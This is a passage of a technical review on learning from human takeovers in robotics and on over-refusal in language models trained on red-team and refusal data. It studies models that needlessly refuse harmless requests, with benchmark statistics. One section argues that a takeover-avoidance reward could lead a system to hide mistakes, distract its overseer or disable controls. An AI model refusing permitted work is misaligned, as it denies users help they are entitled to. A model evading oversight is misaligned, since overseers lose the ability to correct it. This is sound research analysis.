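Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, keep success and failure as the learning signal but divide each run by who was in control. Crediting every step of a rescued run that succeeds would reinforce the mistake that made the rescue necessary, while penalising every step of one that fails would include the person's attempt to help. Their method, Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning, treats the parts of a run as follows.

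| Part of a run with a takeover | Gets the run's outcome as a label? | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before the last takeover | No | Stays in the record without credit or blame |
| Person in control | No | Example to copy |
| Policy after the last takeover | Yes | Estimates the chance of success |

One part of the value network estimates the chance of success, $p_v$. Another estimates the number of steps left, using successful stretches only, including human ones. The policy then copies its own actions from successful stretches with the weight

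$$g=1+\tanh\bigl((1-p_v)A_v+p_vA_e\bigr)$$

$A_v$ measures how much an action improves the chance of success, and $A_e$ measures whether it makes faster or slower progress than expected. If success is 90% likely and an action makes no progress, $A_v$ is 0 and $A_e$ is −1, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.28. If success is 20% likely and an action raises the log-odds of success by 1 while making normal progress, the weight is 1.66. The policy therefore learns mainly to avoid failure in risky states and wasting time in ordinary ones.

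Removing the label from the drift avoids giving it false credit, but it also removes any signal about whether the drift was good or bad. That signal has to come from runs that end badly without a rescue. Fang and colleagues let about half of the failing runs fail without help, which is reasonable for a robot packing a pencil pouch but much less so for a car.

Fang and colleagues ran tests on three two-armed packing tasks. The starting policies succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of trials. Success rose to 60%, 78% and 22% after the first stage of training, and to 92%, 88% and 38% for the best versions after further rounds. A rival method that trained on equal parts demonstrations and corrections did worse than the starting policy on two of the tasks, which they attribute to a bias towards the states in which people intervened.

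No experiment removes the division of credit while leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The closest competing method also uses a different value estimate and discards steps below a threshold instead of weighting them. The results therefore support the method as a whole, but they can't show how much the division of credit contributed.

### Marking actions as better or worse than expected

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines demonstrations, corrections and autonomous runs in a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use it in *π\*0.6* to train a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

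After each batch of robot runs, RECAP does the following.

1. A person marks each run as a success or a failure.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The network rates each recorded action by comparing the predicted time left before it with the prediction 50 steps later.
4. The robot model trains on all the actions, with an extra text input that marks each one as positive or negative.
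5. In use, the input is normally set to positive, so the model produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with that mark.

Suppose the network predicts 200 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 130 instead of the expected 150. The robot has saved 20 steps, so the action's rating is +20. If the later prediction is 170, the rating is −20. The developers set the cut-off so that about 40% of actions from the robot's runs usually count as positive. Bad actions can stay in the training data because they are marked, so the model doesn't learn them as examples of good behaviour.

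RECAP always marks human corrections as positive, whatever the value network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but warn that takeovers disrupt the task and vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to demonstrate solutions the robot would not find by itself. They rely on autonomous runs to improve details such as speed. For the simpler laundry task, they left corrections out because the robot was already nearly as fast as the people who would have corrected it.

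Unlike Fang and colleagues' method, which divides rescued runs, the value network learns from the time that actually remained in each run, including time under human control. A mistake followed by a quick rescue and a success may therefore look like a small delay.

Adding the robot's own runs and the corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On box assembly, where each round had 600 autonomous runs and 360 with takeovers, completions per hour fell at first, then doubled after the second round. On the simpler laundry task, two rounds of autonomous runs alone raised completions by 50%. Corrections are therefore not always necessary, but no experiment compares training with and without them on the same task.

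The other ablations don't settle the question either. RECAP beat two other ways of training a policy from the same value estimates, but that comparison used the laundry task without corrections. In another test, RECAP taught the robot to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and success reached 97%. According to the main text, this test used no intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it.

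### Judging the policy without its rescuer

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, object that a value network like RECAP's describes the mixture of people and old policies that produced the record. A state near the kerb can look safe because a person usually took over there. ALOE estimates what would happen if the current policy kept control. For an action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$, its value moves towards

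$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy $\pi$, even if the record shows a person acting at that point. In practice, ALOE evaluates whole sequences of actions at once and uses the lowest of several estimates, since the policy's choice may be missing from the data.

ALOE also ends a stretch of policy control at the takeover and labels that stretch a failure. This penalizes the mistake that led to the takeover, which Fang and colleagues do not do, but it also penalizes the policy when the takeover was unnecessary.

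| Method | Phone packing | Laundry | Sorting | Phone assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successful data | 43.3% | 43.0% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Weighted copying, values from recorded outcomes | 65.0% | 52.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' version of RECAP | – | – | – | 70.0% |
| ALOE | 80.0% | 58.7% | 87.0% | 95.0% |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison because both methods weight recorded actions the same way and differ mainly in how they estimate value. ALOE was ahead on all four tasks, by 6.5 to 15 percentage points. The comparison with RECAP covers only one task and uses a reimplementation, so it is weaker evidence about the original system. During training on phone assembly, the share of human-controlled frames fell from 81.2% to 6.0%.

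### Corrections as limits on the policy

In Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, corrections are neither a reward nor a set of actions to copy. A frozen robot model proposes an action, and a residual policy adjusts it to earn more reward for completing the task. The corrections train another network to predict how a person would change the proposal and how consistent people are in each part of the movement. The adjusted action $a$ must then satisfy

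$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat a_i$ is the predicted human choice for part $i$ of the action, $\sigma_i$ is its predicted spread, $D$ is the number of parts and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed limit. A deviation of 0.1 contributes 1 to the sum if $\sigma_i$ is 0.1, but only 0.11 if $\sigma_i$ is 0.3. The policy therefore has to stay close to the predicted human choice where corrections agree, but can look for better actions where they vary. On one task, the spread differed about threefold between the robot's joints.

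Average success on four tasks rose from 38.8% to 91.2%. With the same amount of online data, the method in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reached 57.5%. That method replaces the model's proposal with the human action in the training data. When Zhao and colleagues removed their correction network and trained directly on the raw corrections, success on a snack-hanging task dropped sharply. On two tasks, they trained and tested only the delicate final phase, so the frozen model still handled the routine part. This leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, provided the developers know where the delicate phase begins.

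### Rewarded for going unnoticed

A policy rewarded for avoiding takeovers can improve its score by driving well or by making mistakes that the overseer doesn't see. The second can happen without any intention to deceive, because training discourages only the mistakes that the overseer catches.

Suppose one policy makes one mistake an hour, which the safety driver catches 90% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.9 an hour. Another makes 20 mistakes an hour, but the driver catches only 1% of them, so its expected penalty is 0.2 an hour and RLIF's reward favours it. The reward can even favour a mistake over the right action if people interrupt the right action more often. A driver who gets impatient with cautious stops at empty junctions, but tolerates slightly late stops, would teach the car to stop late.

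The theorem by Luo and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the overseer takes over with the same probability, above one half, whenever an action is worse than the yardstick by more than $\delta$. If that probability were 95%, the expected penalty would be 19 an hour for the 20 mistakes and 0.95 for the single mistake, so the policy would gain nothing by hiding its mistakes. But the assumption requires the overseer to detect every kind of serious mistake equally well, and drivers don't. Even if it holds, flaws smaller than $\delta$ go unpunished, and the last term of the bound allows for their accumulated effect.

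The experiments don't test the objection directly. Random takeovers remove the information from the signal, but they don't create blind spots that a policy could settle into. The walker test with a poor judge comes closer because the judge's errors were systematic. Performance in that test fell by about two-thirds. The best evidence comes from the Atari games, where the learning program found situations that the automatic blocker misjudged. However, the blocker was a neural network, and a person might not have had the same weaknesses.

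Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, start from the related worry that an agent may learn to prevent interruptions if they reduce its reward. Their condition for safe interruption is, roughly, that interruptions should not change what the agent learns to treat as the best behaviour. Some algorithms, including Q-learning, can satisfy this condition because they can evaluate a policy other than the one the agent followed.

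RLIF breaks the condition by design, because it learns only from interruptions. Using a similar algorithm does not help when the interruption is part of the reward. How serious this is depends on what the policy can do. A robot arm inserting a peg has few ways to avoid a takeover other than inserting the peg properly. A system that could distract its overseer, hide information or disable the controls could avoid takeovers by doing so, and this reward would give it a reason to.

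Checking the result separately weakens the incentive to hide mistakes. RECAP and ALOE both use a judgement of whether the task succeeded, so a hidden mistake that ruins the result still counts against the policy. This check would still miss late braking on a trip that ends safely.

Random reviews of stretches without a takeover can measure how many mistakes drivers miss, and they could also supply penalties. If developers reviewed 5% of these stretches and subtracted 20 points for each missed mistake they found, every mistake would lower the reward by about one point on average, whether or not the driver caught it. The policy with 20 hidden mistakes an hour would then lose about 20 points instead of 0.2. The penalties would be rare and large, which would make learning noisier. Reviewers would also need to see what the driver missed, for example by using sensor data not visible from the driver's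 seat.

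## Does red-team and refusal data skew language models in the same way?

Red-team and refusal data skew language models in the same way, up to a point. A model trained only to refuse harmful requests also starts refusing harmless ones that sound similar, much as a car trained only on takeovers brakes on clear roads. In the clearest experiment, this training raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from 2% to 74%. The problem looks much smaller in current products. The newest models with published figures refuse fewer than 2% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in their developer's own tests, although separate filters around some of them block more.

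### How developers make the data

Red-team data consists of conversations in which people or programs try to draw harmful output from a language model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early version of this process, in which participants tried to make an AI assistant say offensive or harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these pairs to train a preference model, a network that gives harmful replies lower scores. Developers can use those scores as the reward when they train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

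Refusal data is simpler. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the model learns to copy the refusal, as in behavioural cloning.

| Supervised car | Language model |
|---|---|
| Drifting towards the kerb | An attack or a harmful request |
| The driver's steering during a takeover | A refusal |
| Driving on a clear road | An everyday request |
| Parking beside the kerb | A harmless request that sounds harmful |
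| The driver's decision to take over | The choice of which requests go into the safety data |
| Braking for no reason | Over-refusal |

Red-team and refusal data only partly match the driving case. A car gets close to the kerb through its own mistakes, whereas a red-teamer pushes the language model toward failure, sometimes with requests that no ordinary user would make. The corrections also differ, because steering away from a kerb depends on the car's angle and speed and returns the car to its lane, while a refusal can use the same few words for any attack and usually ends the task. A model can therefore learn to refuse easily, but it can also easily refuse when it shouldn't.

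### Anthropic's first assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early account of the problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

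The training used two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they attacked the model and picked the worse one. The core dataset contained about 44,000 comparisons of the first kind and 42,000 of the second. The preference model turned each reply into a score $r$, and the difference between two scores gave the probability that people would prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$:

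$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{r(B)-r(A)}}$$

Picking the worse reply matters because the conversation continues from it. Suppose a red-teamer asks for help with a bank robbery and picks a reply that suggests a disguise over one that refuses. The preference model can still learn that the refusal was better, but the next two replies come from an assistant that has already begun to help. The data doesn't include the conversation that would have followed the refusal. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so roughly three-quarters of all comparisons came after at least one such choice.

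Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The data showed the models what not to do. A better reply might explain why the request was harmful and try to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". Their models could get a very good score by recognising an attack and saying they could not answer.

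The reward also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{starting model})$$

In principle, this penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, as Mandlekar and colleagues did with a robot by training it on its own earlier actions. But the penalty had little effect. $\lambda$ was only 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. By the first formula, a score difference of 0.1 means only a 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply.

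The researchers believed they had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. On red-team prompts, the trained model's scores were at the extreme upper end of those in the comparison data, while on ordinary prompts they were still within the usual range. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but they don't show how much of the damage came from picking the worse reply and how much from a stock refusal being easy to learn.

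Preference models trained mainly on data about either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. A model trained mainly on attacks would therefore tend to give the higher score to the less helpful of two answers to an everyday request. The proportions of the two kinds of data affected larger preference models less.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and their later models were both helpful and much less harmful. They also planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply to an attack instead of the worst. Crowdworkers had found this confusing in early trials, because they were trying to provoke harm and then had to reward the reply that avoided it. The models date from 2022, and Anthropic has replaced them many times since.

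### How to measure over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal, which is refusing a request when a safe and plausible answer was possible. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. It should be reported with the refusal rate on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero.

*XSTest* (2023) provides 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts. One safe question is how to blow up a balloon, which resembles how to blow up a building. Another is about Harry Potter's criminal history. One version of Meta's Llama 2 called the balloon question "not meaningful" and did not answer it.

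*XSTest* attributes needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts too strongly to particular words. If "blow up" appears in the safety data mostly next to refusals, the model may refuse whatever comes after the phrase. This resembles the needless braking of the car without a kerb sensor, except that the car lacks the information it needs. The language model does receive the word "balloon" but has failed to learn how to use it, so more varied data should help.

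*OR-Bench* automatically generates harmless prompts of this type in much larger numbers. It also gives a harder example, from OpenAI, in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief might ask for the same list to use it, and could also claim to own a shop. The person's intention may not be in the text at all, in which case no amount of training on the words alone can recover it.

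Developers can sometimes supply other evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily, and on a wider range of subjects, when the user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The flags act as something like the missing sensor, though their value depends on how accurate they are.

Both tests deliberately use questions close to the refusal boundary, such as ones about balloons or shoplifting, so they don't measure how a model handles everyday requests. A model that refuses 74% of these questions might still help with nearly every request for a recipe or spreadsheet.

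### Refusal training on one political topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, ran the experiment that comes closest to training a robot on corrections alone. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. A civics tutor, for example, should explain an election but refuse to write targeted propaganda for it.

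They built the refusal data for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as follows.

1. A program divided politics into subtopics and then into specific aims.
2. It wrote harmful requests in the voices of 38 political characters, from moderates to radicals, at a range of lengths.
3. Qwen3-8B answered each request with an added instruction to refuse.
4. A classifier called WildGuard checked whether the answer was a refusal.
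5. The researchers trained the model to give the accepted refusals without the added instruction.

The classifier is a second filter on the data. With only one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) would have dropped out because the classifier accepted no refusal for them. These may be the hardest cases, since the model failed to refuse them even when told to. Retrying with stronger instructions cut the number to 79.

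The table compares the original model with one trained for four passes on the more complete set of refusals. The training included no harmless requests.

| | Original model | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers on three wider tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 2.00% | 74.00% |

The wider tests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, cover many kinds of harm besides politics. Training the model to refuse political propaganda thus seems to have made it safer on subjects it had not trained on. But the model also refused 185 of the 250 harmless questions, up from 5.

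López-Ávila and colleagues say that the safety gain cannot be separated from the rise in refusals. The reason is clearest if the rate of unsafe answers is split into two factors:

$$P(\text{unsafe answer})\approx\bigl(1-P(\text{refusal})\bigr)\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{the model answers})$$

All these probabilities are for harmful requests. A model that recognises harm can bring the first factor close to zero, but so can a model that refuses anything sensitive. Both models get the same excellent score on the three tests because the tests use harmful requests. Distinguishing them requires harmless questions, and on those the trained model behaved much more like the one that refuses anything sensitive.

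Another of their runs suggests that much of the safety gain depended on the extra refusals. The model was trained for 12 passes on data that included 5,000 harmless requests with answers. It refused 13.2% of the XSTest questions and gave unsafe answers 18.5% of the time on the wider tests, so most of the safety gain was gone. The harmless answers may not explain the whole change, because the refusal data was also slightly different and longer training sometimes made models less safe.

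A model can be trained to give few unsafe answers without refusing this many harmless requests. The researchers based their method on an earlier one called ThinkSafe, which trained the same model on many kinds of harmful request. Its published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three tests, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The prompts and settings may not match exactly, but the difference is large, which suggests that training on one narrow topic taught the model too little about how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

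Qwen3-8B got much better at its target task and worse at similar harmless requests, whereas in the *RECALL* collapse the targeted tasks suffered most. One likely reason for the difference is that each refusal is a complete response to a complete request, so the data has no missing beginnings. Training on failures alone did no harm in Kazoom and colleagues' sentence-pair experiment, but those failures included all three possible labels, while the refusal data taught only one response.

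Adding harmless examples helped, and the source of the answers mattered. In one comparison after four passes, a model trained with answers from another dataset refused 15.2% of the XSTest questions. The rate was 5.2% when the researchers instead used Qwen3-8B's own answers to almost the same requests and checked that none was a refusal. Unsafe answers rose modestly. The checking may have contributed as much as the source, because the answers from the other dataset were not checked in this way.

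### Harmless requests beside the boundary

The researchers also generated pairs of requests on the same subject with different aims. One harmless request asks about the Australian Border Force's role in carrying out the 2020 refugee policy. The paired request asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Training used about 5,000 of the harmless requests. On these, it penalised the model when its predictions moved away from the original model's, rather than simply training it to copy answers. This is a much stronger constraint on changes to ordinary behaviour than the one Bai and colleagues used.

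The test used 1,539 new pairs from an earlier version of the prompt generator. These results come from different training runs than the one that produced 74% over-refusal.

| | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

The model refused 443 fewer harmless requests and 64 fewer harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each kind of request occurs and how much harm a missed refusal does. If 1,000 harmless and ten harmful requests of this type arrived each day, the boundary data would prevent about 288 needless refusals a day and let through one extra harmful request about every two and a half days. That might be acceptable for propaganda, but it would not be for help with a biological weapon.

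The benefit did not extend to XSTest. When López-Ávila and colleagues added a checked version of the boundary data in a later comparison, over-refusal fell from 53.0% to 4.6% on the pairs but stayed at 13.2% on XSTest. In a second model, a Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the pairs and rose slightly on XSTest, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Training on harmless political questions seems to prevent over-refusal mainly on other harmless political questions, just as replay in *RECALL* had to cover whatever the robot should keep.

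The definition of a correct refusal here is a policy choice. Many people would expect a general assistant to write a critical essay about a border agency, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundary is not objective. The generated prompts also contain errors. One harmless request is about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened, so a good answer would have to correct the question.

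The large effects are probably real, but small differences between runs are weak evidence, because XSTest over-refusal differed by up to eight percentage points when the researchers repeated three training recipes with a second random seed. The experiments cover one topic, and most use one model. The researchers used WildGuard both to select refusals for training and to judge refusals in the tests, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both.

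### Over-refusal in late 2026

Current assistants are far from 74%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives results for five models on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. The harmless requests concern sensitive subjects in the same 16 policy areas as the harmful ones. "API" means the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. "App" means the model on claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt includes safety instructions.

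| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, app | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

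The trade-off remains, but it is small. All four models available in the app had higher rates of both safe handling and over-refusal there than on the API. For Fable 5.1, safe handling was 4.9 percentage points higher and over-refusal was a third of a point higher. The difference comes from the instructions, not new training data, so the table doesn't show how the red-team data affected these models.

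These rates aren't comparable to the XSTest results, because the requests are different and Anthropic chose its own. A score of 0% may also mean that the test has become too easy to detect the remaining problem. The test counts requests that the model declined to engage with, so a vague or overcautious answer would presumably pass, just as a robot's success rate can miss needless braking.

Averages over many subjects can hide a problem in one of them. In cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

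Users may also meet blocks that the table leaves out, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which include classifiers that detect dangerous biology and cybersecurity work. The table gives Fable 5 an over-refusal rate of 0.01% without a system prompt. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in its main index to an older model, mostly on science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

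Anthropic has since loosened some of these filters. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help an attacker (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless work. The successor released in November also has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

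For a biologist with a harmless question, a block from a filter is as unhelpful as a refusal from the model, but the causes can differ. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the cybersecurity filters because Fable 5.1 is more capable in that field, and a developer can narrow such a margin without retraining the assistant. A habit of refusing learned from lopsided data is harder to remove.

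## How is over-refusal repaired, and do the robot remedies carry over?

Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one study, 248 such requests reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 unrelated ones, although training on them also let a few more harmful requests through. Of the robot remedies, choosing the right ordinary data matters for language models too, while stepping in earlier helps mainly when a model acts over many steps.

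### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Suppose someone asks a model to help create a testimonial video in which actors pose as real users of a product. Only the deception is harmful, but if the training data pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that ask for help, involve making a video or mention endorsing a product. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

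They use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the triggers from harmful training requests.

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a request.
2. It rewrites the request, changing only what it must to remove the harm.
3. The researchers give GPT-4o the new version. If it doesn't answer helpfully, they repeat the extraction.

A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request for legal ways to open one and retrieve documents.

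The researchers then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which at first refused only 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, but it may have learned to refuse everything. A more informative test included harmless requests in the training data. The model then refused 71% of the rewritten requests, but only 45% of loose paraphrases that left out some of their details. It therefore refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful original.

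If resemblance is the problem, the rewritten requests should also be good training data. Xue and colleagues paired them with helpful answers and compared them with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Both training sets included the same harmful requests.

| Test | Before safety training | With about 22,000 generic samples | With 248 matched samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
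| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HEx-PHI) | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The model refused less often on every harmless test when trained with the matched samples than with the generic ones, but it was also less safe. It still refused more than before safety training. The figures depend on a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude way to detect refusals. But a Qwen model showed the same pattern, refusing 43% of the general questions with generic data and 15% with matched data.

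This comparison changes both the number of samples and their content, but another test helps separate the two. When the researchers paraphrased the matched requests so that each could lose one detail, refusals of general questions rose from 21% to 55%. When each could lose several details, refusals reached 60%, about the same as with the generic data. The benefit therefore came from the resemblance, and a large amount of generic data did not make up for its absence.

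In *Safety for Whom?*, training on harmless political requests reduced over-refusal mainly on politics. The matched requests here came from harmful requests on many subjects, which may be why they reduced over-refusal more widely.

### Training on prompts that sometimes defeat the model

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, come closest to training a language model deliberately at the edge of failure. They started with 5,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised by role-play, hypothetical scenarios or similar tricks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered each one 64 times, and three classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful. A prompt's difficulty is

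$$h(p)=\frac{\text{harmful replies to prompt }p}{64}$$

The model always answered 2,607 of the prompts safely, so there was nothing to correct. It always failed on five others, so there was no safe reply to copy. The remaining 2,388 formed the training pool, each paired with one of the model's own safe replies. The main version trained on the harder half, which included prompts with as few as about six harmful replies in 64, so the model usually handled many of these "hard" prompts well.

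This selection works much like the overseer's gate. A prompt enters the data only if the model sometimes fails on it, so the data leaves out attacks the model handles reliably, just as human-gated DAgger leaves out uneventful driving.

To limit over-refusal, the researchers added harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as a long role-play that ends in an innocent request. The model answered each of these four times, and the researchers kept a prompt if at least one reply was not a refusal. They then alternated harmful and harmless prompts during training.

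| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half of the attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half of the attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and attack-like harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
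| Random half and attack-like harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone made the model much safer, but it also refused about a third of plain harmless prompts. Training on a random half of the attacks caused nearly as many of these refusals as training on the hardest half, so selecting the hardest attacks was not the main cause. The choice of attacks mattered more when the mixture included harmless prompts. The hardest half then protected better against jailbreaks than the random half, but the model refused 49% of attack-like harmless prompts, compared with 30% for the random half. A smaller Llama model showed the same trade-off.

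The model generated the safe replies itself, so training on a model's own words does not prevent over-refusal if those words are mostly refusals. Gupta and colleagues argue that plain harmless prompts would not have been enough, because over-refusal occurs mainly on prompts that look like attacks. They did not test mixing hard attacks with plain harmless prompts, but Xue and colleagues' results support this argument.

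### Changing the refusal signal inside the model

Another repair changes the model's internal representation of a request. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, call their method ACTOR. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers choose a layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ clearly and calculate

$$R=\text{average activation for harmful prompts}-\text{average activation for harmless prompts}$$

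This vector points roughly from answering towards refusing. For a prompt with activation $a$, the part that lies along $R$ is

$$\mathrm{Proj}_R(a)=\frac{R\cdot a}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

Training moves harmless prompts, including the alarming ones, towards $a-\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_R(a)$ and harmful prompts towards $a+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_R(a)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

Suppose $R$ is (2, 0), a harmless prompt has the activation (3, 1), and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The part along $R$ is (3, 0), so the target is (2.7, 1). For another harmless prompt, an activation of (1, 1) would move only to (0.9, 1). The correction is larger for harmless prompts that the model leans more strongly towards refusing. When the researchers moved every prompt's activation by the same amount, the model produced nonsense.

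ACTOR trains a single layer and needs no example answers. The table shows average compliance on five sets of harmless prompts that sound alarming, and refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
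| Gemma, 7B | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The gain was large for both Llama models but small for Gemma. Some of it came from the training data, which included 100 alarming but harmless prompts from the same sources as four of the five tests. On the smaller Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning with example answers reached 81.3%, so changing the activations seems to have added about nine points. On the fifth test, which supplied no training prompts, compliance still rose from 76.0% to 93.7%.

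ACTOR's main results do not include disguised attacks like those Gupta and colleagues used, so its effect on jailbreaks is less clear. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company can apply it to its own model, but a customer who uses that model through an API cannot.

### Expert corrections for language-model agents

The repairs described so far apply to single replies. An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. A mistake in one turn changes the input it gets in the next, as a steering error does for a car. Several research groups have therefore adapted DAgger for agents, using a stronger model (the teacher) to correct a weaker one (the student).

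In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student start repairing a software bug, then have the teacher take over at a random turn and finish the repair. They keep the run if the repaired program passes its tests, but train only on the teacher's steps. The student's steps remain as context, so the new model learns what to do after them without learning to repeat them.

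This choice made a large difference for a student with 32 billion parameters. Before the extra training, it solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It solved 40.0% when the researchers excluded the student's own steps from the training loss, but only 31.8% when they included them. A 7-billion-parameter student, tested on a different set, SWE-bench Lite, reached 17% either way.

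Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, follow the original algorithm more closely. Either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acts at each turn, but the teacher labels every turn and the student trains only on those labels. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 23.4% when it was trained to copy complete teacher runs. A variant in which the teacher took over once and finished the task reached 27.3%.

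Labelling every turn is practical here because the teacher is a program, so much of the case for gathering data only during takeovers disappears.

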